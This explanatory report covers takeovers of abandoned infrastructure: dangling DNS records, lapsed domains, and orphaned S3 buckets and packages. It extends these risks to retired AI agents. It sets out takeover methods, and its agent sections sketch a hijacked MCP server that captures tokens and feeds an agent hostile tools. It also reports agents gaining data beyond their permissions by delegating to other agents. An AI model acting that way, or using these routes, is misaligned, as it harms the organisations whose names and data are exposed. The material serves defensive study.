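# Abandoned Infrastructure Takeovers and the Safe Decommissioning of AI Agents

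## What is an orphaned deployment, and why can a stranger take it over?

An orphaned deployment is a service, software package or AI agent that still exists, or that others still rely on, although nobody is responsible for it any more. Organisations routinely leave them behind when a project ends or its staff move on. Somebody switches off the visible part, but the associated names, accounts and permissions remain. Much of what remains is harmless, but a stranger can claim some of it, often for the price of a domain name or a cloud account.

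Suppose a company runs a website at foo.com on a server rented from a cloud provider. An entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, sends visitors to the server's address, 1.2.3.4. The company closes the site and gives up the server, but nobody deletes the entry. The provider eventually rents 1.2.3.4 to another customer, whose machine then receives every request for foo.com. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show how little the attack requires. Without breaking into anything, an attacker can collect domain names, check whether each one leads to a cloud resource that still responds, and use an account with the provider to register those that don't. Some of the hijacked sites found in the study had valid certificates, the files that make a browser show a connection as secure.

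Programmers know the same fault as a dangling pointer. A program keeps the memory address of some data, releases the memory, and later reads from the old address, which may now hold something else. A DNS entry that still points to a resource its owner has released is therefore called a dangling record. The DNS fault is worse because control is split. A program controls both its pointer and its memory, but with foo.com, the company controls the record and the provider controls the address, and either can make changes without the other knowing. The provider also rents the address to anyone who pays.

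### Names that come free again

The entry for foo.com is an A record, which ties a name to a numerical address. A CNAME record ties a name to another name. For example, shop.foo.com might lead to foo-shop.azurewebsites.net, a name the company chose on Microsoft's cloud when it set up the shop. An NS record lists the servers that handle lookups for a whole domain, so a stranger who gains control of one of those servers can redirect much more than a single page.

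Any of these can dangle. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020) defines a record as dangling when it points to an expired resource, and a dangling record as vulnerable when someone other than the intended party can get control of that resource. Owners should delete the record as soon as they release the resource, but often they don't. DNS doesn't remove a record when its target is gone, so the record can stay there indefinitely.

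The difficulty of the second step depends on the type of resource. Cloud providers assign numerical addresses at random from a large pool, so an attacker who wants exactly 1.2.3.4 may have to rent and return many servers. To claim foo-shop on Microsoft's cloud, the attacker types "foo-shop" into a form. An earlier scan had counted more than 700,000 domains pointing to cloud addresses that were available to claim, yet Frieß and colleagues found no takeover of a numerical address among the real attacks they identified. The attackers chose resources whose names they could enter themselves, so the example of foo.com and 1.2.3.4 is the clearest but not typical.

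Domain registrations are also temporary. When a registration under an ending such as .com expires, the registrar (the company that sold it) may delete the name at once or keep it renewable for 1 to 45 days, according to *Part V*, a renewal guide from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. After deletion, the old holder has 30 days to restore the name. The name is then pending for 5 days, after which the first person to request it can register it (ICANN, 2018). A lapsed name therefore becomes available 35 to 80 days after it expires. Some buyers register names the moment they become available, a practice known as dropcatching.

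A new holder of foo.com doesn't need a dangling record, because they can now write every record of the domain, including the one that sets where its email goes. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) describes a further risk in systems outside the DNS that use domain names as identifiers. If such a system does not keep its own resources independent of the name, whoever acquires the name also acquires the resource and everything accumulated under it.

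Software packages depend on names in a similar way. A project lists the packages it needs by name, and an installer fetches whatever code is stored under those names in a registry, a public index of packages. Anyone who can log in to a maintainer's account can publish new versions, and registries usually reset a forgotten password by emailing the maintainer. If that email address is on an expired domain, whoever registers the domain next can request the reset email and receive it.

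### The parts of a deployed agent

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, applies the term "AI agent" to software that has its own identity and permissions and uses a language model to work with outside systems. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, whereas ordinary software follows steps a programmer fixed beforehand. To a service it calls, however, an agent is just another client program with a login, so much of what engineers know about abandoned logins applies to it unchanged.

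A deployed agent has more parts than a website has, and different people often control them.

| Part | What it is | What can remain when the project ends |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that chooses the steps | The provider's model, which serves other customers too |
| Instructions | Standing text that sets the agent's task and manner | The saved configuration |
| Credentials | Keys and tokens for other services | Any that nobody has revoked and that have not expired |
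| Triggers | Whatever starts a run: a person, a schedule, a web request | The schedule, and the address that accepts requests |
| Tools | Functions the agent can call, often on other people's servers | The servers, under their own operators or under new ones |
| Skills | Folders of instructions and scripts | Installed copies, and the published original |
| Memory | Notes the agent keeps from one run to the next | The store, sometimes shared with other agents |
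| Public address | Where people and other agents reach it | Links, saved copies of the address, the domain |
| Human owner | The person who answers for all of the above | Often nothing |

Everything in the table except the owner can outlive the project and work without an owner. For example, Anthropic's service for hosted agents requires only a name and a model to define an agent, according to *Define your agent*. The service has no dedicated owner field, but a developer can record the owner in the free-form metadata, as one of Anthropic's examples does.

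Most agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and functions. An AI application connects to an MCP server, a program that provides tools, data and ready-made prompts. The Model Context Protocol specification treats tools as arbitrary code execution and says developers should trust a server's descriptions of its tools only if they trust the server. This advice assumes that control of a trusted server doesn't change.

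MCP servers have their own registry, still in preview, and its names depend on the older systems. The Model Context Protocol guide for publishers explains that a name with the prefix, or namespace, io.github.alice belongs to whoever can log in to GitHub, the code-hosting site, as alice, while one with the prefix com.example belongs to whoever can place a proof in the DNS records of example.com or on its website. The registry checks the proof when the publisher logs in, so a server's name shows who controlled the account or domain on that day. Somebody who buys example.com after it lapses can supply the same kind of proof.

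Skills are simpler. Agent Skills, the site of the open format, describes a skill as a folder with one required instruction file and optional scripts. The agent reads only each skill's name and description at the start. When a task matches, it loads the full instructions and may run the scripts. A skill can therefore sit unused for months and still take effect when a matching task comes up.

Credentials tend to be stored separately from the agent. On Anthropic's service, they are kept in a vault that belongs to one end user, and a session of the agent gets access to the vault when it starts. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that the vault stores each MCP credential under the server's web address and that the service sends the token automatically when the agent connects there. Anthropic renews the token whenever it expires if the customer has supplied the means to do so. Memory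 is also stored separately. Several agents can share one memory store, and developers can manage it independently of any of them, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. Deleting an agent can therefore leave its users' credentials and its memory in place.

An agent also doesn't need a person to start it. Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* gives the example of a compliance scan that starts every Friday at 8 p.m. New York time. Other agents start when a request reaches a webhook, a web address set aside for that purpose. If the webhook doesn't check a signature on the request, anyone who knows the address may be able to start the agent.

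An agent that works for other agents also needs an address where they can find it. In Agent2Agent, a protocol Google published in 2025 for passing tasks between agents, they find it through a file called an agent card, which is kept at a fixed location on the owner's domain. The card lists what the agent can do, where to send it work and how to log in. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) notes that every tool tries this location first. The domain's next owner can put a new card there and have the work sent anywhere.

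### Inbound references and outbound authority

Once the company has given up its server, the old website at foo.com can do nothing, so all the danger comes from whatever still calls it. An inbound reference is anything that still points to or calls a retired thing, such as a DNS record, a link on somebody's page, a line in a configuration file, or a saved copy of an agent card. Inbound references let a stranger impersonate what used to be there. They are hard to remove because most belong to other people, whom the former owner may not know about.

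A retired agent may also have outbound authority, which is what it can still do in other systems through its keys, tokens and permissions. The agent, or anyone who manages to start it, can go on reading files and sending messages with the access it had on its last working day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges this authority in five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. Every action a tool carries out should trace back to something a person delegated. When an agent is orphaned, the people who delegated its authority have gone but its tokens still work, and a service that checks only whether a token is valid cannot detect that they have gone.

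An agent may be able to do more than its own credentials suggest. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an analysis by the security company Arrakis of agents in its customers' systems. Some agents could pass a task to a second agent, which ran it under the second agent's credentials. The first agent then received results that its own permissions would not have given it, even though no permissions were transferred.

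DNS studies mostly measure inbound references, by counting records whose targets no longer exist and sometimes tracking who claims those targets. Retired agents can leave behind both inbound references and outbound authority, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. South argues that an organisation should not only revoke a retired agent's current credentials but also delete its identity and pass the deletion on to every connected system, so that nothing remains to pose a threat later. This is sound advice about outbound authority, though it is still partly a plan because the proposed standard for describing agents in such systems is a draft. It doesn't address inbound references, such as a DNS record or a card on a lapsed domain.

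Both can happen in one incident. Suppose a small vendor runs an MCP server under its own domain, goes out of business and lets the domain lapse. A customer's agent still has the server's address, and the vault still holds a token stored under that address. The domain's next holder sets up a server there and receives the token the next time the agent connects. The token may be worthless by then, if it opened only the vendor's own service. The stranger still gains a good deal, because the agent now gets its tools and their results from the stranger's server, at an address the customer once decided to trust. Each step is ordinary, but the scenario is deduced from how the vault works and is not an observed attack.

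### Persistence, hijack and drift

One of three things happens to an orphan. The least dramatic is that it stays in place. The Friday scan still runs, reads what it always read and writes a report for a team that no longer exists. About three quarters of the enabled agents in the Arrakis analysis had not run for 60 days but still had their access. "Nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it," Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, told Pogorelec. Even a deliberate shutdown can be partial. On Anthropic's service, archiving an agent ends its schedule and prevents new sessions, but sessions already under way continue. If the schedule is only paused, people can still start runs by hand.

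*AI Debris* (2026) uses persistence in a broader sense, in which a withdrawn AI system keeps influencing how people behave and make decisions. Such influence may well occur, but the paper's decommissioning protocol is a proposal, and its indicators still need validation. The persistence of a token or schedule is much easier to establish, because one can test whether it still works.

A hijack needs an outsider who claims foo.com's old address, publishes under an abandoned project's name, or calls an unguarded webhook. Frieß and colleagues distinguish the hijack, in which the attacker acquires the name, from the abuse that follows. This distinction matters because a researcher who claims an abandoned name to count its visitors has carried out a takeover but harmed nobody. The webhook case is different because the attacker claims no abandoned name and only starts something that its owner never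 switched off.

Drift can happen without a stranger or bad intent, because the things around an agent can change while its configuration stays the same. A scheduled deployment on Anthropic's service keeps the same version of its agent even when a developer publishes a newer one, but the MCP servers that the agent connects to can still change. Their operators may add a tool, rewrite a description or move to another host, all under the old name. An attentive owner can handle these changes as routine maintenance, but if there is no such owner, the permissions that somebody approved for the old set of tools now apply to whatever the server currently offers.

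Most of the evidence on which shutdown and inventory practices reduce the number of orphaned deployments comes from DNS records, expired domains and package registries, which are older than agents. This evidence applies best where an agent depends on the same names and accounts, as the MCP registry does. It is a weaker guide to outbound authority, because a dangling DNS record holds no keys.

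## How common are dangling DNS records, and what do attackers do with them?

Nobody knows how many dangling DNS records there are. Published counts range from a few hundred to more than 700,000, largely because researchers searched different lists of names and accepted different kinds of proof. The evidence about attackers is better. From 2020 to 2023, one team monitored a list of cloud-hosted names, which grew to three million, and found about 20,000 hijacks. Most of them served spam meant for search engines.

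### Counts from 2016 to 2026

Daiping Liu, Shuai Hao and Haining Wang published the first paper on dangling DNS records in 2016. They started with the 10,000 most popular sites in a public ranking, 2,700 .edu domains and 1,700 .gov domains. According to *Can I Take Your Subdomain?*, they then guessed subdomains (such as shop.foo.com under foo.com) from a list of 20,000 entries. They checked whether anything still answered at these names and counted 467 dangling records. In 2018, Kevin Borgolte and colleagues instead started with 130 million domains that already pointed to cloud addresses. More than 700,000 of them, about half a percent, pointed to an address that someone else could rent.

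*Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2021) reports a search of about 26 million subdomains of 50,000 popular sites. The researchers confirmed 1,520 exploitable subdomains at 887 of the sites, including those of CNN, Harvard and Cisco. To confirm a few of them, they had to attach the subdomain to their own test account, and they released it immediately afterwards. Outside services that the site had stopped using, such as a hosted shop or blog, accounted for 83% of the weaknesses. The rest came from records that pointed to expired domains.

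In 2023 Mingming Zhang and colleagues followed the chain of records behind each name and found about 10,000 vulnerable subdomains among the top million sites. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) covers only content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites on servers around the world so that pages load faster. The researchers collected 89 million subdomains, kept the 337,284 that belonged to customers of 45 such networks, and found that 1,449 of those were dangling.

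The four totals can't be compared to find a trend over time, because they count different things. The studies found 467 records, 700,000 domains, 887 whole sites and 10,000 subdomains. The totals also depend on which sites and subdomains each study checked. The 2021 search found on average 13 times as many subdomains per site as Liu, Hao and Wang had, and a site with more subdomains is more likely to have a vulnerable one. About 15% of the sites with over 50,000 subdomains were vulnerable. So were 7.3% of .edu domains, against 1.8% of .com domains. A researcher who adds universities to the list will therefore find a higher rate of vulnerable domains, even if the domains themselves haven't changed.

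The standard of proof affects the estimate even more. In the 2021 search, another 187,498 subdomains pointed to cloud addresses that seemed vacant. The researchers called these "potentially vulnerable" because their test could mistake a working machine for a vacant address. The share of the 50,000 sites with a problem was 1.8% counting only confirmed cases and 28% when potential cases were included.

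The security company Silent Push, which sells a service that finds dangling records, ran into the same difficulty with a newer sample of 12,527 domains, all belonging to organisations that invite outsiders to report flaws. *Danglegeddon* (2026) reports 85,254 "raw" dangling records, of which 16,544 were worth reviewing. The company says it automated the takeover of about 4,000. Another 7,000 needed further checks, and about 5,000 of those turned out to be safe because the cloud provider had its own safeguards. The same domains can therefore be said to have 85,000 dangling records or 4,000 takeovers. The second figure is uncertain because the report does not make clear whether the company claimed all 4,000 names or only showed that its script could.

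Measuring a trend would require testing the same list of names in the same way every year. *DNS takeover the full journey and redemption* cites industry research of roughly this kind, in which subdomain vulnerabilities rose by "as much as 25%" between 2020 and 2021. Because this is a second-hand upper figure for a single year, it doesn't establish that the problem has grown since 2016, though it may have.

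### How a scanner decides that a resource has gone

Some of the error comes from the test itself. Researchers cannot see a cloud provider's customer list, so they send a message to the resource and take a lack of reply as a sign that the owner has left. Frieß and colleagues compared three such messages on one set of cloud-hosted names. An ICMP ping, which checks whether a machine is reachable, got replies from 72% of the names. A TCP connection on the usual web ports succeeded for 93%, and an HTTP request for a particular site's web page got replies from 89%.

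A scanner that relied on pings would therefore have listed 28% of these names as dead, while one that requested the page would have listed 11%. Many working servers ignore pings. TCP checks, in contrast, can make a dead site look live. A single cloud server often hosts sites for many customers, so it will accept a connection even if the site the scanner is checking no longer exists.

The early scans combined several tests, so the size of their error is hard to work out. Borgolte and colleagues pinged each address and tried 36 ports, and they treated the address as vacant only if nothing replied. This avoids many of the false alarms that pings alone produce, but a rented machine behind a strict firewall still looks vacant. The method also can't detect when a site has been removed from a shared server that other sites still use.

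Counts of dangling records that use silence as the test can also miss records that attackers have already used. Attackers had already hijacked the names in the comparison, and most of those names replied because the attackers were running websites there. A scan for dead resources would have passed them as healthy. Finding such records takes a different kind of study.

### Three years of watching for hijacks

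In January 2020, Frieß and colleagues began monitoring about 1.5 million cloud-hosted domain names of large organisations. After a couple of months, they noticed that some dead sites were online again. These sites belonged to unrelated companies but showed similar maintenance notices in various languages. The sites also had thousands of other pages hidden behind the notices.

The researchers built their list from government domains, the Fortune 1000, the Global 500, a million popular sites and 9,933 university domains. They looked up every known subdomain and kept those that led to a cloud service. Over three years, they added new names from a commercial feed, and the list grew from 1,508,273 to 3,101,992. Each week they fetched the front page of each site and, if that was inconclusive, the sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages.

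The hard part was telling a hijack from a redesign, since companies often change their websites. The team looked for groups of sites that had changed in the same way within a short period, then read the new pages themselves. A program extracted signatures from the malicious pages, such as the misspelled phrase "Comming soon", the sudden appearance of a sitemap with several thousand pages, a change of language, or terms used by gambling sites. The team tested each signature on a large set of clean sites and discarded any that matched.

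In 89% of the groups with identical changes, the sites had at least two different registrars and owners. The changes in those groups are therefore hard to explain as one registrar updating an advertising page that it had put on all its unused domains. The team also wrote to the victims, and more than 300 organisations confirmed the abuse.

Over three years, the team found 20,904 hijacks of 17,698 distinct names. The paper does not explain the difference, but repeat hijacks of the same name would account for it. The hijacked names made up about 0.6% of the final list. The share of large companies affected was much higher, with 31% of the Fortune 500 and 25% of the Global 500 having at least one hijacked name. One organisation had more than 100. Both measures are fair, and they differ because a large company can have thousands of subdomains, and a single forgotten one is enough for it to be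 counted.

Many hijacks ended within 15 days, but over a third lasted more than 65 days and some more than a year. The team timed each hijack from the first malicious page it recorded to the day the owner corrected the DNS record, so these durations mostly measure how long owners took to notice and act.

The number of simultaneous hijacks rose through 2022 and 2023. Frieß and colleagues read this as a sign of a growing problem, but their list of names doubled during the study, and a longer list would show more hijacks even at a constant rate. They also used certificates to estimate when hijacking began. Someone who has hijacked one subdomain can usually obtain a certificate only for that name, whereas owners often get certificates that cover many. Single-name certificates for the hijacked subdomains clustered in two weeks of the summer of 2017 and again in late 2022. The team concluded that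 attackers were collecting vulnerable names by mid-2017, about a year after Liu, Hao and Wang described the weakness.

### What the hijackers did with the names

About 75% of the malicious pages were meant to manipulate search results. Search engines weigh a domain's age and reputation, and a subdomain benefits from its parent's reputation. A gambling page on an old university or company domain can therefore rank well above the same page on a new domain. Of the domains involved, 98.5% were more than a year old, and the great majority were more than a decade old.

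The attackers uploaded almost 500 million files, an average of 31,810 per site. Many were doorway pages, which exist to appear in search results and send visitors to another site. Two thirds of the hijacked domains carried gambling content, much of it in Indonesian. Links on the pages carried a referral code that identified who had sent each visitor to the gambling site. The gambling site paid the referrer a little for a page view, more if the visitor opened an account, and still more if the visitor spent money. Attackers paid this way have little reason to care which company a domain name belongs to, as long as the name has a good reputation.

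Earlier researchers had worried more about malware and stolen logins, but Frieß and colleagues found little malware on the hijacked sites. They retrieved 2,628 program files, most of them copies of Android gambling apps, and antivirus scanners labelled only two as Trojans.

Stolen logins are harder to rule out. When somebody signs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a cookie in their browser, which sends it back with each request to show who they are. A company can set its cookies so that browsers send them to every subdomain, including one that a stranger controls. An attacker who runs a full web server there receives all of these cookies. One who controls only a storage folder has to collect them with a script on the page, and site owners can mark cookies so that scripts cannot read them. The team saw few signs of such theft. They found 83 login cookies for sale on criminal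 markets that matched subdomains hijacked at the time, but these came from only three subdomains. In the published version of the paper, Frieß and colleagues add a test of 10,000 popular domains. An attacker with a hijacked subdomain could have stolen some cookies at 65% of them, and login cookies at 23%.

Browsers and security products use blocklists to warn people about dangerous sites, but only 135 of the thousands of hijacked domains appeared on even one antivirus company's list.

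The team's method probably shaped these results, because it started from groups of sites that had changed in the same way and so was good at finding mass campaigns. An attacker who took one subdomain, copied the company's login page and sent the link to twenty employees would have produced no such group and perhaps no signature. The 75% is a share of the abuse the team could detect, so it is good evidence that search-engine spam was very common but much weaker evidence that targeted attacks were rare.

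### Names that anyone can type

The paper's main result is that in every hijack the team found, the attacker had taken a resource whose name the customer picks, like foo-shop. Anyone who looks up the dangling record can see the old name, so an attacker knows which name to register.

The published version has a table of hijacks by cloud service, covering services from Microsoft (Azure), Amazon (AWS) and the app-hosting company Heroku.

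| Cloud service | Names monitored | Hijacks | Hijacks as a share of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Traffic Manager | 140,183 | 2,980 | 2.13% |
| Azure CDN | 37,360 | 461 | 1.23% |
| Azure Web Application | 690,779 | 8,347 | 1.21% |
| AWS S3 | 1,137,613 | 5,876 | 0.52% |
| AWS Elastic Beanstalk | 138,523 | 668 | 0.48% |
| Heroku | 30,532 | 146 | 0.48% |
| Azure Cloud Service | 299,494 | 1,060 | 0.35% |
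| Azure virtual machines | 565,684 | 983 | 0.17% |
| Four other Azure services | 61,824 | 0 | 0% |

(The paper prints 0.21% for Traffic Manager, but its own figures give 2.13%.)

The rates differ by a factor of twelve among services that all let customers choose names. Free choice of names made these hijacks easy, but it doesn't explain why attackers took so many more web applications than virtual machines. Perhaps customers abandon some kinds of resource more often, or are more likely to leave the DNS record behind, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

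Frieß and colleagues also report no hijacks on Google Cloud, which gave its customers random names. This fits their explanation, and random names may well be a good remedy. But the result is weak evidence, because the monitored names in the table add up to the full 3,101,992 without any row for Google Cloud, so a reader cannot tell how many Google names there were to hijack.

Azure's Blob storage service shows why the missing number matters. It is one of the four Azure services with no hijacks among 20,389 monitored names. Yet in 2026 Silent Push took over abandoned Blob resources behind subdomains of a US federal agency and a large French bank. Attackers had evidently avoided Blob for some reason other than its safety.

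The team's method would also have picked up spam on seized numerical addresses, so the attackers seem to have left those alone. *Taking over US Treasury subdomains for $3 each*, published by the security company Intruder in November 2026, shows how much it costs to seize one. Intruder's researchers collected subdomains of organisations that reward people for reporting flaws, and stored the addresses those subdomains pointed to. A script then rented 25 addresses at a time from Amazon, compared each with the stored list, kept any match and returned the rest. Amazon tended to reassign addresses the script had just returned, so the script moved to another region after each round.

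In 48 hours the script went through 450,000 different addresses and found 28 that a target's DNS record still pointed to. Five of the affected subdomains belonged to the US Treasury. Each takeover cost about $3. Amazon then banned the account.

The odds were about one in 16,000 per address, which would make the method impractical for somebody who wanted one specific address. Intruder's method works because it accepts any match from a long list of targets, and spammers can do the same. Borgolte and colleagues estimated in 2018 that seizing addresses would be affordable. Attackers between 2020 and 2023 probably ignored addresses because typed names were easier to claim, with no need to rely on chance and no risk of being banned partway through. If providers stopped releasing typed names, the same attackers could seize addresses instead for a few dollars.

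### Domains whose DNS hosting has lapsed

An owner can renew a domain every year and still lose control of it. Many owners buy a domain from a registrar but have a second company run its name servers. If the contract with that company ends, the registrar's records still send lookups to its name servers, which no longer hold any information about the domain. Some DNS hosts don't check who owns a domain, so a stranger can open an account there, add the domain and write any records they like without the owner's registrar password.

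The security companies Infoblox and Eclypsium called such domains "Sitting Ducks". KrebsOnSecurity, a news site about computer crime, reported their findings in July 2024. Eclypsium estimated that about a million domains were open to this kind of takeover and that criminals had hijacked at least 30,000 since 2019. These figures can't be used to calculate the share of exposed domains that attackers take, because the million is an estimate for one moment, while the 30,000 accumulated over five years, during which many domains must have become exposed and then safe again.

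The weakness had been known since at least 2016, when the researcher Matthew Bryant showed how to take over at least 120,000 domains through faults at large hosting companies. In 2019 spammers used free accounts at the registrar GoDaddy to seize thousands of domains, from which they sent bomb threats and blackmail emails. GoDaddy says it fixed the fault soon afterwards. A 2020 academic study of outdated NS records reported only 628 hijackable domains, so these counts vary as widely as those for cloud resources.

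Many of the exposed domains seemed to be on automatic renewal at the registrar after their DNS hosting had expired. One was clickermediacorp.com, which the brand-protection firm MarkMonitor had registered for CBS Interactive in 2009. Scammers appear to have claimed it at the DNS host DNSMadeEasy. Another was anti-phishing.org, which a non-profit that tracks phishing had registered in 2003. Brand-protection firms register names like these so that criminals can't. Automatic renewal kept the domains registered without anyone having to check that their DNS hosting still worked.

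These hijackers gain more than most of those in the cloud study, because they control the whole domain's DNS records and can send email in its name. They used the domains for phishing, large spam operations and controlling malware. Some groups built networks that redirect web visitors from site to site to hide where the traffic comes from and where it goes.

The DNS hosts mostly blamed the owners. Steve Job, the founder of DNSMadeEasy, told KrebsOnSecurity that a host which is not also a registrar has no real way to check who owns a domain. DigitalOcean compared the owners' mistake to leaving the keys in an unlocked car, though it said it was looking for ways to reduce the harm. Job's argument is hard to accept as it stands, because other hosts had found a way to check ownership. They gave each new customer a random set of name servers, and the domain worked only after the customer entered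 those servers at the registrar, which requires the owner's login.

### Hazy Hawk and later campaigns

In February 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs noticed suspicious pages on ahbazuretestapp.cdc.gov, a subdomain of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Infoblox suspected a DNS hijack because a criminal was unlikely to have invented such a name. The subdomain was an alias for a website name on Microsoft's cloud, ahbdotnetappwithsqldb.azurewebsites.net, which an attacker had hijacked. Judging by the names, someone at the agency had probably set up a test application and later removed it without deleting the DNS record.

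Infoblox named the attacker Hazy Hawk. Its other victims included the state of Alabama, Australia's health department, UC Berkeley, University College London, Deloitte and PwC, according to Hackread's *Hazy Hawk Attack Spotted Targeting Abandoned Cloud Assets Since 2023*. Hazy Hawk takes over names the way Frieß and colleagues described, then puts up hundreds of pages that benefit from the parent domain's reputation.

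Infoblox's *Hazy Hawk* describes services that sort visitors to hijacked domains and send them to fake antivirus warnings, technical-support scams, phishing pages and malware downloads. Gambling spam mainly harms the domain owner's reputation, whereas these pages are meant to defraud whoever clicks. The case shows that the same cheap takeovers can support fraud, but Hazy Hawk is a single actor, so it can't show that hijackers in general have moved towards it.

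Finding dangling names has also become faster. Silent Push's *Welcome to Danglegeddon* explains that the company used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to write scripts for its 2026 simulation. The scripts matched the subdomains of the simulation's 12,500 targets against a public list of cloud services known to allow takeovers, and checked which resources were available to claim. The process also found vulnerable providers missing from the list. Within hours, the company had a working script for mass takeovers. Criminals had managed without such help for years, so AI mainly makes the work faster and reduces the skill required.

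Silent Push's estimates of possible damage are much less convincing. The company mentions losses of hundreds of billions of dollars in the pharmaceutical industry, but its comparison is to NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack of a very different kind. It concedes that a hijacked subdomain is not an intrusion, and that an attacker could reach internal systems only if the victim made further mistakes.

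### What nobody has measured

A security team with a list of its own dangling records can't use these studies to estimate how many of them attackers are likely to take. The scanning studies counted dangling records but didn't track who claimed them. Frieß and colleagues followed names for three years, but most names on their list led to working websites, so the 0.6% is a share of all cloud-hosted names, not just dangling ones. An estimate would require a list of names known to be claimable on a certain date and a record of what happened to each.

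It is also uncertain how many of the 20,904 cases began with a dangling record. Infoblox's *Domain Shadowing* (2026) describes attackers who put gambling promotions on government and school domains by getting into the DNS settings of domains still in use and adding subdomains. The result looks much like a takeover of an abandoned name. Frieß and colleagues identified hijacks largely by page content, so their total may include some ordinary break-ins. About 1% of their sites had hidden Japanese pages beside the original content, which suggests a break-in to a live site. Abandoned resources are still the likelier explanation for most cases, given the long silence before many sites revived and the confirmations from victims.

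The studies are also mostly about websites. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* left out MX records, which direct a domain's email, because its subject was attacks on the web. Silent Push points out that anyone who claims the server behind a dangling MX record receives the organisation's mail, including password-reset links. Frieß and colleagues looked at the pages that sites showed visitors, so they would have had very little to detect if an attacker served a blank page and recorded whatever other programs sent.

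None of the counts lists AI agents separately. But the attackers in the cloud study chose names by price and reputation, regardless of what the resource had been used for. An agent's old address on a company subdomain would therefore suit a gambling spammer as well as an old shop's would, if the name was free to claim. Unlike a shop's address, an agent's gets much of its traffic from other software, which doesn't detect that the page now shows gambling content and may keep sending data to the new holder.

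## What keeps calling an address after its owner has left?

The callers recorded so far are mainly software. Researchers have claimed abandoned names and logged requests from sources including update checkers, build tools, mail servers and network appliances. In one experiment, about 150 abandoned storage folders received more than eight million requests in two months. The requests can continue for as long as the calling software stays installed, because the domain name system doesn't notify programs when a name has a new holder.

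In each of these experiments, researchers find a name that other people's systems still refer to but nobody holds, and register it in the ordinary way. They point the name to a server that records where each request comes from, what it asks for and often which program sent it. The server returns an error or a blank page, so callers get about as much as they would from an unregistered name. Afterwards the researchers transfer the name to somebody who will keep others from registering it, because letting it lapse again would recreate the danger.

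*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes a study in which researchers bought expired domains in August 2022. The domains had once hosted images listed in datasets for training AI models, so anyone who later tried to download those images would send requests to those domains. Each home page explained the study and gave a contact address for former owners who wanted their domain back. Every other page returned an error, and the researchers promised to delete their logs when the study ended.

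### Eight million requests for missing files

Amazon's S3 service stores files in folders called buckets. Customers choose the bucket names, and a stranger can claim a name after the owner deletes the bucket. In late 2024 the security company watchTowr began searching for references to buckets that no longer existed, concentrating on those that seemed to have belonged to governments, Fortune 500 companies, technology firms and large open-source projects. The researchers registered the names that looked interesting. According to watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later*, the exercise cost a little over $400, including the logging.

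The requests came from government networks in the United States (NASA among them), Britain, Poland, South Korea and elsewhere, and from military networks, banks and universities. The company traced them by looking up the callers' numerical addresses in public records. This identifies a network but not the machine or person using it, so a request from a university might have come from a student's laptop. A few callers were easier to identify. The log contained the Amazon user names of employees at a company that makes VPN appliances, which let staff connect to an office network from outside. These employees were trying to set up cloud systems from a template in a bucket their own company had abandoned.

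A stranger holding these buckets could have returned malicious files, but whether they did any damage would have depended on what the caller checked.

| Caller | What it requested | What stood in the way of a malicious reply |
|---|---|---|
| Linux package installers (apt and yum) | Updates for an antivirus program | A cryptographic signature on the packages |
| Mac apps that use the Sparkle update library | A list of new versions | A signature check on the update, but by default none on the list |
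| Build servers | Descriptions of the packages a program needs | Optional signatures, which watchTowr thinks almost nobody checks |
| VPN appliances starting up in the cloud | Their configuration | No check that watchTowr reports |
| A build script for Bosh, a tool that manages virtual machines | A Windows program | Nothing |

In the antivirus case, the vendor had moved its updates to a new address, but installed copies kept calling the old one. The signatures protected them, because a stranger who holds the bucket still doesn't have the vendor's signing key. Sparkle gives weaker protection because its unsigned list includes release notes shown to users, and a stranger could use the notes to tell people to download a "fresh copy" by hand. The VPN appliances were probably the most exposed, since whoever writes an appliance's configuration controls the appliance. The company inferred from the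 requests what these machines were, and their vendor never explained why they called that bucket.

Some of the requests were for products that no longer worked. Houseparty, a social network, closed in 2021, yet watchTowr received requests for its Mac app and updates from almost 3,000 addresses. A bucket that had supplied fabric.io, a retired crash-reporting tool, was among those that drew over a million requests from build servers. The oldest datable case is a bucket that the Emscripten project, which makes a compiler, removed from its documentation in March 2015. People or programs were still requesting its installer more than nine years later. The bucket's name may have become available later than March 2015, so it is uncertain how long a stranger could have claimed it.

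The log probably includes some calls that would not have led to a compromise. For example, the program requesting virtual machine images identified itself as a "box verifier" for an online catalogue of such images. That sounds more like an automatic check of old links than somebody building a machine from an untrusted source, which is how watchTowr describes the requests.

Disposing of the buckets was harder than acquiring them. The company returned a few to vendors it already dealt with. Returning the others would have meant finding the right person in a large organisation and making sure that person was entitled to the bucket. Amazon took over nearly all of them and blocked the names.

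### An obsolete directory and some old backdoors

WHOIS is a decades-old service for looking up who registered a domain. Each domain ending, such as .com or .mobi, has its own WHOIS server, and programmers usually write the server's address directly into their tools. The operator of .mobi moved its server to a new name some years ago, and the old domain expired in December 2023. watchTowr's *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* reports that the company bought the old domain and put a server there on 30 August 2024. Within hours, the server had received queries from 76,000 addresses, and by 4 September it had received 2.5 million queries from more than 135,000 systems. Many of these were mail servers, whose spam filters look up the domains of incoming messages.

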